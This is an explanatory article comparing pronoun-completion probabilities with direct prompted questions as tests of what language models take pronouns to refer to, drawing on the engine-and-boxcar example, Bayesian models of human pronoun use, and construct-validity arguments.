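# Pronoun prediction and direct questions as tests of what language models take pronouns to refer to

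## What are the two tests, and what would make either of them valid?

In "The engineer attached the engine to the boxcar and sent it…", the pronoun "it" may stand for the engine, the boxcar, or the train that the two now form. Each of these is a possible referent, the linguists' term for the thing an expression picks out. Researchers have two main ways to test how large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, interpret such pronouns. They can stop the text just before the pronoun and measure how probable the model finds "it" and "them" as the next word, or they can show the model the sentence and ask what "it" refers to. The two methods can give different results for the same sentence, and it is not obvious which result to believe, or even whether the two methods measure the same thing.

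Çokal, Filik and colleagues, in *Anaphoric reference to mereological entities*, take the example from a corpus of real conversations about planning rail freight. One speaker asks the other to hook up an engine to a boxcar at Elmira and send it to Corning. The other speaker never asks whether "it" means the engine or the boxcar, and the plan is the same either way because the two move together. One theory is that listeners in such cases leave the referent open. A rival theory is that they settle firmly on the train. So "no particular referent" may be the right answer even for people.

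The train also shows that a referent is different from an antecedent, which is the earlier text that introduced the referent. "The engine" and "the boxcar" are both candidate antecedents, but the train has no antecedent because the word "train" never occurs. Researchers call a combined object like this a mereological entity, and any test that lets a model choose only among earlier words will miss it.

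### The two tests on one sentence

Developers train a language model to predict text. Given the beginning of a text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) treats this probability, written P(token | context), as the basic unit of everything such a model computes. To produce text, the software picks one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats.

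A pronoun-completion task directly measures the probability a model assigns to each pronoun. Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?*, gave three models the text up to "sent" and recorded the probabilities of "it" and "them". They did the same for a matching sentence in which the engineer detaches the engine from the boxcar, so no train is formed. "Them" clearly refers to the two objects. "It" fits the engine, the boxcar and the train equally well, so the task can distinguish reference to one thing from reference to two, but it can't identify which one thing is meant. Dang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

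Prompted interpretation asks the model directly what a pronoun can refer to. The same study used four prompts: list every possible referent of "it"; choose the referent from a list; say whether "it" can refer to the train; say whether "it" is ambiguous. These prompts differ in more than wording, because the second and third mention the train before the model answers, while the first leaves the model to come up with it.

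The kind of model limits which test will work. A base model is trained only to predict text, so it may follow a question with more questions, which is a plausible continuation. An instruction-tuned model is also trained to follow requests. In *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility*, Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that base models could not reliably follow even an instruction to continue a sentence, so they used four instruction-tuned models instead. Completion works on both kinds, but only if the developer lets outsiders see the probabilities, which developers often do not. Hu and Levy left ChatGPT and GPT-4 out of their experiments for that reason, and two days before a conference accepted their paper, OpenAI withdrew access to arbitrary token probabilities for another of its models. A researcher who compares completion results from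 an open base model with prompted answers from a closed chatbot is therefore comparing different models as well as different tests.

### Task and readout

Even on a single model, the two tests differ in both what the model does and how the researcher measures it. In the completion task, the model chooses a pronoun, and the researcher reads the choice from probabilities. In the prompted task, the model identifies a referent, and the researcher usually reads a written reply. If the results differ, either difference could be responsible. Researchers can vary the task and the measurement separately, using the engine sentence in all four combinations.

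| What the model must do | What the researcher reads | With the engine sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a pronoun | Probabilities | Stop after "sent" and compare "it" with "them" |
| Choose a pronoun | Generated text | Stop after "sent", let the model write on, note the first pronoun |
| Identify a referent | Probabilities | Ask whether "it" can be the train and compare "Yes" with "No" |
| Identify a referent | Generated text | Ask what "it" refers to and read the reply |

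In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) used both versions of pronoun choice to test whether models use the right pronouns for people. In the probability version, a short text states the pronouns of someone called Reise and later leaves a blank where a pronoun belongs. The researchers fill the blank with each pronoun in turn and check which one makes the whole text most probable. In the text version, the model continues a sentence about an actor, Jaime, whose pronoun is "they", and the first pronoun in the continuation counts as the answer. One small model continued with "she". The first pronoun may refer to somebody else, so the researchers also had people check 2,400 continuations.

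Sometimes the pronoun alone is enough to identify the referent. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) had models complete "Gary scared Anna because…", where "he" would normally mean Gary and "she" Anna. The pronoun can't distinguish between the engine, the boxcar and the train, because all three take "it".

Referents can also be inferred from probabilities. *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (2023) replaced an ambiguous pronoun with a blank and compared the log probabilities of the candidate noun phrases in that position. In 28 of the 200 examples, a candidate was several tokens long. Each extra token adds a negative log probability, which lowers the total, so the paper averaged the log probabilities across the tokens in each phrase. Dang and colleagues used a simpler method, adding "the" after "sent"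 and comparing the probabilities of the nouns that could follow. This needs no instruction, but it also leaves no pronoun in the text, so it measures which object the model expects the sentence to name. Using it as a test of reference requires the further assumption that "it" would have meant the same object.

Lam and colleagues came closest to changing one thing at a time. They asked models yes-or-no questions about whether a pronoun referred to the subject of the previous sentence, and recorded the written answer in one condition and the probability of "Yes" in another. The written answer carries less information because the models always wrote their most probable token, so a "Yes" at 51 per cent would look the same as a "Yes" at 99 per cent.

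"Prompting versus probability", a common label for the dispute, is rather misleading, because researchers can also use probabilities to score answers to prompts. Hu and Levy give the example "The keys to the cabinet". In the direct method, they compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" after those words. In the prompted method, they first ask what word is most likely to come next, and then compare the probabilities of the same two words. Their question is a metalinguistic prompt, meaning an instruction that asks for a judgement about language. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) scored its metalinguistic prompts for word prediction in the same way. In both papers, the two methods differ only in whether the researcher asks the model a question or lets it continue the text.

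In their first experiment, Çokal and colleagues gave people a text that already contained "it" or "them" and had them pick the referent from a list: engine, goods wagon, train, engine and goods wagon, or not sure. In the second, people completed a text that broke off after the pronoun, then underlined what the pronoun referred to. Underlining could show the engine, the wagon or both, but it could not distinguish the train from the engine and wagon taken together, because the text had no word for the train. Since both experiments had people identify referents rather than choose between "it" and "them", neither is directly comparable to a test in which a model chooses the pronoun.

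The word "production" is used for two quite different abilities. Dang and colleagues use it to mean predicting the right pronoun for given referents. Lam and colleagues use it to mean choosing whom to mention next. In their test, the model reads "John infuriated Bill" and continues the story, and the result is which of the two men it mentions. A claim that models resemble people "in production" could therefore be about either ability. It is safer to speak of choosing a pronoun, choosing whom to mention next and identifying a referent.

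### Three meanings of "represents the referent"

Suppose a model replies that "it" refers to the train. Papers on the subject might then report that the model represents the train as the referent, which can mean at least three things.

The weakest claim is that the model behaves as if it had worked out what the pronoun refers to. Completion and prompting give evidence only for this claim, however carefully researchers run them.

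A second meaning is that an outsider can read the referent from the model's internal activity. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes the usual method. The researcher records the activity that many texts produce, labels each text with the property of interest, and trains a separate small program, a probe, to predict the label from the activity. If the probe succeeds, the activity R carries information about the property z. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, spells this out as mutual information:

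I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z)

H(R) is the average surprise in observing R, and H(R | z) is the average surprise that remains once z is known. The difference is above zero whenever knowing either R or z reduces uncertainty about the other, which is an easy condition to meet. In the engine sentences, for example, the train is available after "attached" but not after "detached", so a probe could appear to find the referent when it is only detecting the verb.

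A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe found. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) makes this point, and *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) accordingly treats a probe's result as an upper limit on the relevant information that a model could be using.

In the third, causal meaning, information about the referent helps produce the output. Researchers test this by changing the model's internal activity and checking whether the output changes. *Amnesic Probing* removed a property such as part of speech from the activity and measured the effect on the model's predictions. It found that the model did not always rely on properties that probes could read easily. Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026), in *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, apply a related method to pronouns. They run a model on "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at" and again with "bike"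 in place of "sister", copy selected activity from the bike run into the sister run, and check whether the probability of "them" falls. A fall shows that the copied activity affects the choice of pronoun. Showing that the activity concerns a group of two people takes further argument, because a bike also differs from a sister in other ways, such as not being alive.

According to Yetman, an internal state represents something if it carries information about it, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. Yetman offers these conditions as jointly sufficient and takes no position on whether each is necessary. A map of Toronto used only to soak up spilled milk carries information about the streets, but nobody uses it to find their way. Behaviour is robust if small changes in the circumstances do not upset it,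 and prompted answers often fail this condition. Looking back in 2026 on their earlier results, Dang and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to the prompt may reflect a gap between what a model knows internally and what it can put into words. They may be right, but their explanation assumes that there is internal knowledge in the second or third sense, and answers that vary with the prompt's wording cannot establish that by themselves.

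### Validity

Psychologists also measure things that nobody can observe directly, and they say a test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the idea to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, define it for language models as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the phenomenon being tested. They reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 53.4 per cent of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity.

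Their scheme separates the phenomenon, the task and the metric. For the completion test on the engine sentence, the phenomenon is what the model takes "it" to refer to, the task is to predict the word after "sent", and the metric is the probability of "it" minus that of "them". The metric suits the task well enough, but the link between the task and the phenomenon is weak, because the numbers could be identical whether the model predicted "it" to refer to the engine or to the train. A direct question fixes that link but weakens another, because to answer well a model must also understand the question and stick to the answer format. Bean and colleagues warn that such extra demands can contaminate a score, and they recommend testing those skills separately.

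None of this shows that either test is simply valid or invalid. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that construct validity is always a matter of degree, and in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, Porada (2025) likewise declines to call any test of reference simply valid or invalid.

One could check the two tests for convergent validity, the degree to which different measures of the same property agree. But Jacobs and Wallach require that the measure used for comparison already have good evidence behind it. Hu and Levy could meet that condition in their word-prediction experiment because the question was what the model predicts, and the model's probabilities are the answer by definition. There is no equivalent measure of what a model takes a pronoun to refer to.

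Without such a standard, agreement between tests can mislead. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of scores that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Two such scores may agree closely because both count arrests instead of crimes, so they share any flaws in the arrest records. Pronoun tests could have a similar problem. Dang and colleagues point out that in a sentence about a shoemaker who strips the leather from a sole, "shoe" is a much more common word than the name of either part. A bias towards common words could push both the noun probabilities and the prompted answers towards "shoe", and the two tests would then agree without measuring reference.

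Disagreement is no easier to read. Porada pictures two thermometers in the same substance, with readings

x₁ = w₁τ + ε₁ and x₂ = w₂τ + ε₂

where τ is the true temperature, each w is how strongly that thermometer responds to it, and each ε is that thermometer's own error. If the readings fail to move together, the fault may lie in the first instrument or the second, and the readings alone do not show which. There is also the possibility that one of them was never measuring temperature. With pronouns this last possibility is a live one: a model's probabilities may be a perfectly good record of which pronoun it expects, and its replies a perfectly good record of how it answers questions about "it", and the two may still part ways because they concern different things.

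Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed measuring several properties, each by several methods, and comparing all the correlations. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) uses this approach to judge explanations of AI models. Scores for the same property should agree across methods, and more closely than scores for different properties measured by the same method. Here the properties would be pronoun choice and referent identification, and the methods would be the two readouts, probabilities and written answers. If a model's written pronouns correlated more strongly with its written answers about referents than with its pronoun probabilities, much of the agreement between the two written measures would come from the shared readout.

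## What does the probability of a pronoun measure?

A model may assign "it" a high probability after "The engineer attached the engine to the boxcar and sent" for two reasons. The text may be likely to mention something next that "it" can refer to, or writers may usually use a pronoun for whatever comes next, rather than "the engine" or "the train". Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, measure the two separately. A referent's next-mention probability is the probability that the text mentions it next, in any words. Its pronoun rate is the probability that the text uses a pronoun when it mentions that referent. A pronoun-completion task gives a single number that combines the two.

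### How the two combine

Suppose the train has a next-mention probability of .40 and a pronoun rate of .5. The probability that the text goes on to the train and calls it "it" is then .40 × .5, or .20. The engine and the boxcar have products of their own, and because only one referent can come next, the products add up to the probability of the word:

P(pronoun | context) = Σ P(referent | context) × P(pronoun | referent, context)

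The sum includes every possible referent, but a referent that does not fit the pronoun adds nothing because its rate for that pronoun is zero.

Somebody who reads "it" and wants to know what it refers to has to work backwards and ask how much of the probability of "it" came from the train. Bayes' rule gives the answer by dividing the train's product by the whole sum:

P(referent | pronoun, context) = P(referent | context) × P(pronoun | referent, context) ÷ P(pronoun | context)

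The completion task measures only the divisor, which is the same for the engine, the boxcar and the train, so it cannot show which of them the pronoun refers to. *A probabilistic reconciliation of coherence-driven and centering-driven theories of pronoun interpretation* (Kehler and Rohde, 2013) applies the same equation to human readers and leaves the divisor out of its discussion for this reason.

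An invented example shows how much the divisor can obscure. Context A is the sentence with "attached", context B is the one with "detached", where there is no train, and every pronoun rate is .5.

| Referent | Next-mention probability in A | Probability that "it" means this in A | Next-mention probability in B | Probability that "it" means this in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | .30 | .375 | .60 | .75 |
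| Boxcar | .10 | .125 | .20 | .25 |
| Train | .40 | .50 | 0 | 0 |
| Both parts | .20 | 0 | .20 | 0 |

In A, the probability of "it" is half of .30 + .10 + .40, which is .40. In B, it is half of .60 + .20, which is also .40. "Them" has a probability of .10 in both, and the other .50 goes to nouns. A researcher who saw only the pronoun probabilities would find no difference between the contexts, yet "it" refers to the train half the time in A and never in B. The probability of "it" can also change when what it refers to does not. If every pronoun rate in A fell from .50 to .25, the probability of "it" would drop to .20, but "it" would still refer to the train half the time.

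Pronoun rates can also differ between referents, and then the referent most likely to be mentioned next may not be the one the pronoun most likely refers to. Suppose a story begins "John scolded Bill." John has a next-mention probability of .3 and a pronoun rate of .8, while Bill has a next-mention probability of .7 and a pronoun rate of .3. The probability that the next mention is "he" referring to John is .3 × .8, or .24, and for Bill it is .7 × .3, or .21. The total probability of "he" is therefore .45, and the probability that "he" refers to John is .24 ÷ .45, or about .53, even though Bill is more than twice as likely to be mentioned next.

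Lam and colleagues point out that a language model computes the probability of "he" from the context, not from a referent it has already chosen. Next-mention probabilities and pronoun rates can still describe the continuations the model might write, however it produces them. We can imagine weighting each continuation by its probability and sorting them all by what they mention next. Some would never make clear what the pronoun refers to, as in the rail-freight conversation where "it" could be the engine or the boxcar, and these would need a separate category.

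### The Bayesian model of human readers

The idea that people combine the two quantities in this way came from a puzzling result. Kehler and Rohde describe a 1994 experiment in which Stevenson, Crawley and Kleinman had people continue stories such as "John passed the comic to Bill. He". People took "he" to mean John 51 per cent of the time and Bill 49 per cent. But when they wrote the whole second sentence themselves, they strongly preferred pronouns for the previous subject and names for anybody else. If writers mostly use pronouns for the subject, we would expect readers to take "he" to mean John.

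In a later experiment by Arnold, 86 per cent of people's references after sentences of this kind were to the recipient. People used a pronoun for only 20 per cent of those references, against 76 per cent of references to the giver, but they mentioned the recipient so often that more of their pronouns still referred to the recipient than to the giver. Kehler and Rohde calculate that a reader who meets a pronoun there should take it to mean the recipient 61 per cent of the time.

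Bayes' rule is a theorem, but the weak form of the Bayesian model can be tested on people because it makes a claim about separate measurements. Some prompts in these experiments end after a complete sentence, and researchers count whom participants mention next and how often they use a pronoun. Other prompts already contain "He", and researchers record whom participants take it to mean. The weak form predicts the second set of results from the first. This prediction would fail if people treated a pronoun they were given differently from one they would have written themselves.

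This kind of failure can't occur when a base model continues a text, because the model computes the same probabilities after "He" whether the researcher typed the word or the model produced it. Asking the model a question changes the context, so the failure can occur there.

The weak form has two competitors. In the Expectancy model, readers take a pronoun to mean the person they expect to be mentioned next, so only next-mention probability matters. In the Mirror model, they take it to mean the person writers most readily use pronouns for, so only the pronoun rates matter. Rohde and Kehler (2014) made the first quantitative comparison of these models in *Grammatical and information-structural influences on pronoun production*. They had 28 students continue stories about two people of the same gender. Some stories used implicit causality verbs, which make one of the two people the likely cause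 of the event. The likely cause is the subject with "infuriated" and the other person with "scolded". Lam and colleagues later tested language models with such verbs.

The table shows how often participants took "He" to mean the subject, and how often each model predicts they would, given the experiment's overall percentages.

| Story opening | Pronoun rate, subject / other person | Expectancy | Mirror | Bayesian | Participants |
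|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John infuriated Bill | 77.5% / 26.6% | 73% | 74% | 89% | 90% |
| John scolded Bill | 80.8% / 21.7% | 26% | 79% | 57% | 62% |
| John chatted with Bill | 85.0% / 16.5% | 54% | 84% | 86% | 86% |

The middle row shows the same pattern as the invented John and Bill example, but in real data. When the prompt had no pronoun, people wrote about the scolder next only 26 per cent of the time, but when it contained "He", 62 per cent of the continuations were about the scolder. The Expectancy model predicts the wrong preferred reading, and the Mirror model overestimates the preference for the scolder.

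Rohde and Kehler also compared the predictions participant by participant, using R², the proportion of the variation in people's readings that a model accounts for. The Bayesian model scored .69, the Mirror model .59 and the Expectancy model .13. The Mirror model's score comes mostly from the large contrast between grammatical subjects and non-subjects. When the researchers looked at one grammatical role at a time, its R² fell to .07.

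One weakness of the experiment is that judges had to work out whom each writer meant. The researchers discarded nearly a third of the 2,240 continuations, about half of those because at least one judge found the pronoun ambiguous. In *Comparing models of pronoun production and interpretation via observational and experimental evidence*, Liao, Boleda and colleagues (2024) asked the writers themselves. Their 200 participants continued 30 passages and then marked whom they had mentioned first. Most of the passages, which were adapted from a large collection of real texts, were more complicated than "John scolded Bill".

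The Bayesian model again had the highest R², whichever way it was calculated. For readings that favoured the subject, it scored .50, against .43 for Expectancy and .03 for Mirror. Including the other person in the calculation raised the Bayesian score to .81 and put Mirror (.62) above Expectancy (.38). The Bayesian model still predicted too few subject readings, partly because of the method. To avoid probabilities of zero, the researchers added one imaginary response to every category. This kept the predictions below 100 per cent, but in 16 of the 90 versions of the passages every participant chose the subject.

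### What moves each quantity

The strong form of the Bayesian model also claims that the meaning of the text, including the verb and how one sentence leads to another, affects whom people expect to be mentioned next but not how often writers use a pronoun. In this model, pronoun rates depend on grammar and on what the sentence is about. If this is right, writers choosing whether to use a pronoun ignore some of the cues that readers use to interpret it.

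There is good evidence that meaning affects who is mentioned next, and with it how people interpret pronouns. In one experiment that Kehler and Rohde report, people continued stories like "John passed a comic to Bill. He". Those told to answer "What happened next?" took the pronoun to mean the giver 34 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent among those told to answer "Why?". Both groups continued the same stories, and only the expected direction of the next sentence differed.

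The type of verb affected pronoun rates much less. Fukumura and van Gompel (2010) compared sentences like "Gary scared Anna", which makes Gary the likely cause, with sentences like "Gary feared Anna", which makes Anna the likely cause. With the two types of verb, people used pronouns for 76 and 74 per cent of their references to the subject, and for 61 and 60 per cent of their references to the object. Verb type had no reliable effect on pronoun rates in Rohde and Kehler's experiment either, even though the two people shared a gender and a pronoun could have confused the reader.

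Changing the grammar did affect how often people used pronouns. After "Amanda amazed Brittany", people used a pronoun for 62 per cent of their references to the subject, Amanda. After "Brittany was amazed by Amanda", they used one for 87 per cent of their references to Brittany, now the subject. Kehler and Rohde explain that a writer who chooses the passive is signalling that the sentence is about Brittany, and that people use pronouns to stay on the same topic. If so, being the subject affects pronoun use mainly because it is a clue to the topic.

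The strong form is the disputed part. Arnold's Expectancy hypothesis, which covers writers and speakers as well as readers, holds that people use more pronouns for referents their audience already expects. Liao and colleagues cite seven studies that found that meaning affects pronoun rates and fourteen that did not. Rosa and Arnold (2015) report in *Predictability affects production* that a person's role in an event, such as giver or recipient, affects the form of reference. Liao and colleagues note that this effect appeared only after participants who hardly varied their wording were excluded.

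Bott and Solstad (2023), in *Production of Referring Expressions is Influenced by the Likelihood of Next Mention*, found effects in German across three sources of next-mention bias. Their method fixes which person the participant must refer to. This helps because people who write freely seldom mention the unexpected person, which leaves few cases from which to estimate a pronoun rate.

The setting may also matter. Ye and Arnold (2024), in *Implicit Causality Affects Pronoun Use in Interactive Fragment Completion Tasks*, contrast the many null results from sentence completion with a positive result from a task where people retold a story with a rich context. Their own interactive version of the completion task found an effect. So did *Predictability affects both pronoun production and interpretation*, which also used an interactive task and suggests that predictability matters more when people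 are actually communicating. Interaction can't be the whole explanation, because other experiments, including Rosa and Arnold's, have found effects without depending on it.

Studies of existing texts have not resolved the dispute, even when they use the same corpus. *Does referent predictability affect the choice of referential form?* (2021) measured how hard it was for a program to identify the referent of a hidden expression in OntoNotes, a corpus annotated to show which expressions refer to the same thing. Across 9,758 expressions, predictability helped explain whether the writer had used a pronoun, a name or a longer phrase, even after the analysis controlled for features such as distance, frequency and grammatical role.

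Liao and colleagues also used OntoNotes, but compared types of connection between sentences. Writers returned to the previous subject more often in narrative sequences ("Then…") than in contrasts ("However…") or results ("As a result…"), but when they did, they were no more likely to use a pronoun. The data favoured, by a factor of about 33,000, a statistical model in which connection type has no effect on pronoun use. That figure is less decisive than it sounds, because the alternative model allowed in advance for very large effects, which counts against it when the true effect is small. The two studies also measured different things, and a program's difficulty with a particular expression can reflect much more than the type of connection between two sentences.

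The dispute affects how to interpret a change in a language model's pronoun probability between contexts. If something like the strong form holds for the model, replacing "attached" with "detached" should not change the pronoun rates, so any change in the probability of "it" comes from next mention. If the Expectancy hypothesis is closer to the truth, both the pronoun rates and next mention may have changed. The experiments with human participants offer little help with the train, because they measured pronoun rates for characters the text had already named. The text has not named the train or given it a grammatical role, so the train's pronoun rate could be quite different from the engine's.

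### Raw differences and pronoun shares

Researchers also have to decide how to compare "it" with "them". Dang and colleagues subtract one probability from the other. Another option is the pronoun share, which is the probability of "it" divided by the summed probability of "it" and "them". The two measures can give opposite results, as they do in the averages for Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models in that study.

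| Verb | "it" | "them" | All other words | Raw difference | Share of "it" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| attached | .363 | .005 | .632 | .36 | 98.6% |
| detached | .507 | .012 | .481 | .49 | 97.7% |

By the raw difference, the model prefers "it" more strongly after "detached". By the share, it does so after "attached", though only just. The reason is that the raw difference depends on how much probability the two pronouns have between them. If T is their total and s is the share of "it", then

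P("it") − P("them") = T × (2s − 1)

Between "attached" and "detached", T rises by about two fifths, from .368 to .519, while 2s − 1 falls by about 2 per cent. Nearly all of the change in the raw difference therefore comes from a change in the probability of words that are not pronouns. Dang and colleagues report that the next most probable word was usually "the", which can begin "the engine" or "the train". If "it" has .40 and "them" .10, and half of each probability moves to "the", the raw difference drops from .30 to .15, but the share for "it" stays at 80 per cent.

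People use "it" more readily after "attached", so Dang and colleagues expected the larger difference there and took the opposite result as a departure from human preferences. The shares do differ in the direction people prefer, but by less than one percentage point. They were also calculated from averages over 44 pairs of sentences, and calculating the share for each sentence before averaging could give a different result. The safest conclusion is that the raw difference did not isolate the choice between one thing and two.

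The share is a better measure of that choice, but it is also affected by differences in pronoun rate. In context A of the invented example, suppose the model usually names the train, since the text has not done so yet, and the train's pronoun rate is only .2. The probability of "it" is then .28, compared with .40 in context B. The raw difference is .18 in A and .30 in B, and the share is 74 per cent in A and 80 per cent in B. By both measures, the model seems less inclined to refer to a single thing in A, although the next-mention probability of single things is .80 in both contexts. The share reflects next mention accurately only when the referents have similar pronoun rates. Even then, it does not distinguish the train from the engine, since the share of "it" is 80 per cent in both contexts when every rate is .5.

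### When only one referent fits

The inference from pronoun to referent works when each pronoun fits only one referent. The sum then has a single term, and Bayes' rule gives that referent a probability of 1. "Them" in the engine sentence comes close to this, because it fits only the two parts together. Dang and colleagues' baseline sentences also qualify. In sentences like "The Michelin chef prepared the dish and served", Qwen gave "it" an average probability of .576 and "them" .007. With "dishes" instead of "dish", "it" got .021 and "them" .478. Nothing else in the sentence fits either pronoun, so the probabilities show whether the model's choice fits the referent.

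"Gary scared Anna because…" is another such case, provided the context contains nobody else. The probability of "he" is still the probability that Gary is mentioned next multiplied by his pronoun rate, and pronoun rates can differ even when no pronoun is ambiguous. Kehler and Rohde report a study with a man and a woman in each story, in which people used pronouns for 98 per cent of their references to subjects and 77 per cent of their references to others. With those rates, if Gary and Anna were equally likely to be mentioned next, "he" would have a probability of .49 and "she" .385, so "he" would have 56 per cent of their combined probability. Dividing each probability by its pronoun rate brings both back to .5. To work out whom a language model expects next, a researcher needs the model's own pronoun rates. They aren't needed to tell whom "he" refers to, because Gary is the only man in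 the context.

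## What happened when both tests were run on the same ambiguous sentences?

Dang and colleagues (2025) started with sentences in which only one referent fits each pronoun. They had GPT-4o write 74 pairs like the one about the Michelin chef, who serves "it" after preparing a dish and "them" after preparing dishes, and they checked every pair by hand. In the completion test, three open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Llama-3.1-8B) all gave the right pronoun a much higher probability than the wrong one. When asked what the pronoun referred to, Qwen and Aya answered correctly every time.

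The models can match a pronoun to a singular or plural noun and answer a simple question about the pronoun, so the two tests agree when only one referent fits. They start to disagree when several do. All three models are small, as the researchers acknowledge, so the results that follow may not hold for larger ones.

### The waiter and the waitress

After "The waiter and the waitress were in the restaurant", the next sentence could begin with "they", "he" or "she". In 2012, the psychologists Moxey, Sanford and Tonks found that people group two characters more readily when their roles overlap. For example, a waiter and a waitress are more likely to be doing the same thing than a waiter and a customer. The word that links the two characters also matters. *Constraints on the formation of plural reference objects*, an earlier paper by Moxey, Sanford and colleagues, examined both influences in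 four experiments. Other studies suggest that people are less inclined to use a plural pronoun after "the waiter was in the restaurant with the waitress" than after "the waiter and the waitress".

Dang and colleagues took 24 items from the 2012 experiment and tested each in four versions, which had either high or low role overlap and used either "and" or "with". They compared the probability of "they" with the higher of the probabilities of "he" and "she". The table gives their raw differences, with the sign reversed so that a larger number means a stronger preference for "they". The shares are a new calculation from their published averages.

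| Model | Role overlap | "they" minus "he"/"she", after "and" | The same, after "with" | Share of "they", after "and" | The same, after "with" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya | High | .148 | .097 | 92% | 76% |
| Aya | Low | .084 | .054 | 86% | 68% |
| Llama | High | .116 | .101 | 91% | 75% |
| Llama | Low | .051 | .051 | 82% | 64% |
| Qwen | High | .147 | .103 | 98% | 85% |
| Qwen | Low | .072 | .048 | 96% | 69% |

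All three models preferred "they" more strongly when the roles overlapped, as people do. After "and", overlap raised the probability of "they" by 60 to 100 per cent and left the probability of "he" or "she" almost unchanged, so the increase came from words that are not pronouns. Overlap may have made the models more likely to mention the pair next, or more likely to use "they" when mentioning the pair. The completion test can't distinguish between these explanations, but in either case there is little doubt about whom "they" refers to.

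The effect of "with" depends on whether the probabilities of "they" and of "he" or "she" are compared by difference or by share. In Llama's low-overlap sentences, changing "and" to "with" raised the probability of "they" from .065 to .116 and that of "he" or "she" from .014 to .065. The difference stayed at .051, but the share of "they" in the combined probability fell from 82 to 64 per cent. That share is lower after "with" in every row of the table. The averages leave out the less probable of "he" and "she", but including it could at most double the singular figure, and the share of "they" would still be lower after "with" even if the figure doubled only after "and".

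The published significance tests don't fit these averages well. They show no reliable effect of "with" for Aya and a very strong one for Llama, although the raw difference changes most for Aya and least for Llama. Large variation between sentences in Aya's results could explain this, but a copying error seems at least as likely, because the paper gives identical statistics for two separate tests on Aya. Dang and colleagues found the effect again in 2026, so it is probably real.

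The researchers ran only the completion test on these sentences, but they ran both kinds of test on the sentences about combined objects, such as the train.

### What people take "it" to mean

The human research on these sentences began with a rating task in 2001. According to Çokal and colleagues, Poesio and Reyle asked people to rate the acceptability of "The engineer hooked up the engine to the boxcar and sent it to London" and a version in which the engineer separated the engine from the boxcar. People rated the hooked-up version higher. They rated the two versions alike when the sentence stopped before "and sent it", so the difference had something to do with the pronoun.

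Poesio and Reyle concluded that readers don't decide what "it" refers to in the hooked-up version, but people would give the same ratings if they took "it" to mean the train. To find out which explanation was right, Çokal and colleagues ran three experiments on what people thought the pronoun meant.

In the first experiment, 40 people read short texts, such as one about delays at King's Cross station. They named the whole object that the two parts would form, then chose the referent of "it" or "them" from a list. The published regression coefficients imply that a typical participant reading a typical text would take "it" to mean the train or both parts about 73 per cent of the time after joining verbs and 28 per cent after separating verbs. When people chose something other than a single part, they mostly chose the train for "it" and the two parts for "them".

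This experiment gave people a strong hint, because they had just named the train when they saw it on the list. In the third experiment, which gave no such hint, students reworded sentences. In one sentence, a carpenter fixes the last leg to a wooden top and checks "it" for defects. One student wrote that the carpenter checked the table, although the word "table" wasn't in the original. The odds that "it" meant the whole or both parts were about 15 times as high after joining verbs as after separating verbs. (The odds are the probability of that reading divided by the probability of the alternative.) The ratio was 18 in the second experiment, where people continued a text and underlined the referent, and 7 in the first.

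The researchers had to discard 283 of the 637 paraphrases, most of them because the wording left the referent unclear. Still, the evidence that people think of the combined object without help is fairly good.

There is much less evidence about which pronoun people would choose. Dang and colleagues cite the study by Çokal and colleagues for the finding that people prefer "it" more after "attached" than after "detached", and they looked for the same preference in the models. But participants in that study never chose a pronoun, because Çokal and colleagues always supplied it. Even the 2001 ratings compared "it" in one sentence with "it" in another, never with "them".

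A model could interpret "it" just as people do and still fail the completion test, because the probability of "it" does not show what the model takes the pronoun to refer to.

### The pronoun result

Dang and colleagues took half of the 44 attach/detach pairs from the materials of Çokal and colleagues and wrote the others to the same pattern. In all three models, the raw difference between "it" and "them" was larger after "detached", the opposite of what the researchers expected, and the effect was statistically significant.

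The table extends the calculation of pronoun shares from Qwen to the other two models.

| Model | Raw difference, attached / detached | Share of "it", attached / detached | Probability of "it" as a multiple of "them", attached / detached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya | .326 / .470 | 97.4% / 97.2% | 37 / 35 |
| Llama | .343 / .455 | 97.5% / 97.5% | 39 / 39 |
| Qwen | .357 / .494 | 98.6% / 97.7% | 73 / 42 |

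No model shows a reversal in the shares. Qwen's two shares are close together partly because both are near 100 per cent. The change looks much bigger as a ratio, with "it" 73 times as probable as "them" after "attached" and 42 times after "detached".

The paper gives probabilities to three decimal places, so the .005 for "them" after "attached" could be from .0045 to .0055. Even with this rounding, Qwen's multiple would be at least 66 after "attached" and at most about 44 after "detached". The differences for Aya and Llama are so small that rounding could reverse them.

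All of these figures come from averages that give more weight to sentences where the two pronouns have a high total probability, so the result for a typical sentence could be different.

A more basic problem with the Aya and Llama figures is that they also appear in the results for the chef sentences. Aya, for example, is reported to have given "it" a probability of .336 and "them" .009 both after "prepared the dish and served" and after the "attached" sentences. All eight of the two models' probabilities match to three decimal places, except that "it" and "them" are swapped for the plural dishes. Different sentences would not produce identical averages like these, so at least one table must contain copied numbers. The duplicates are in both the preprint and the version Dang and colleagues published at a workshop in November 2025.

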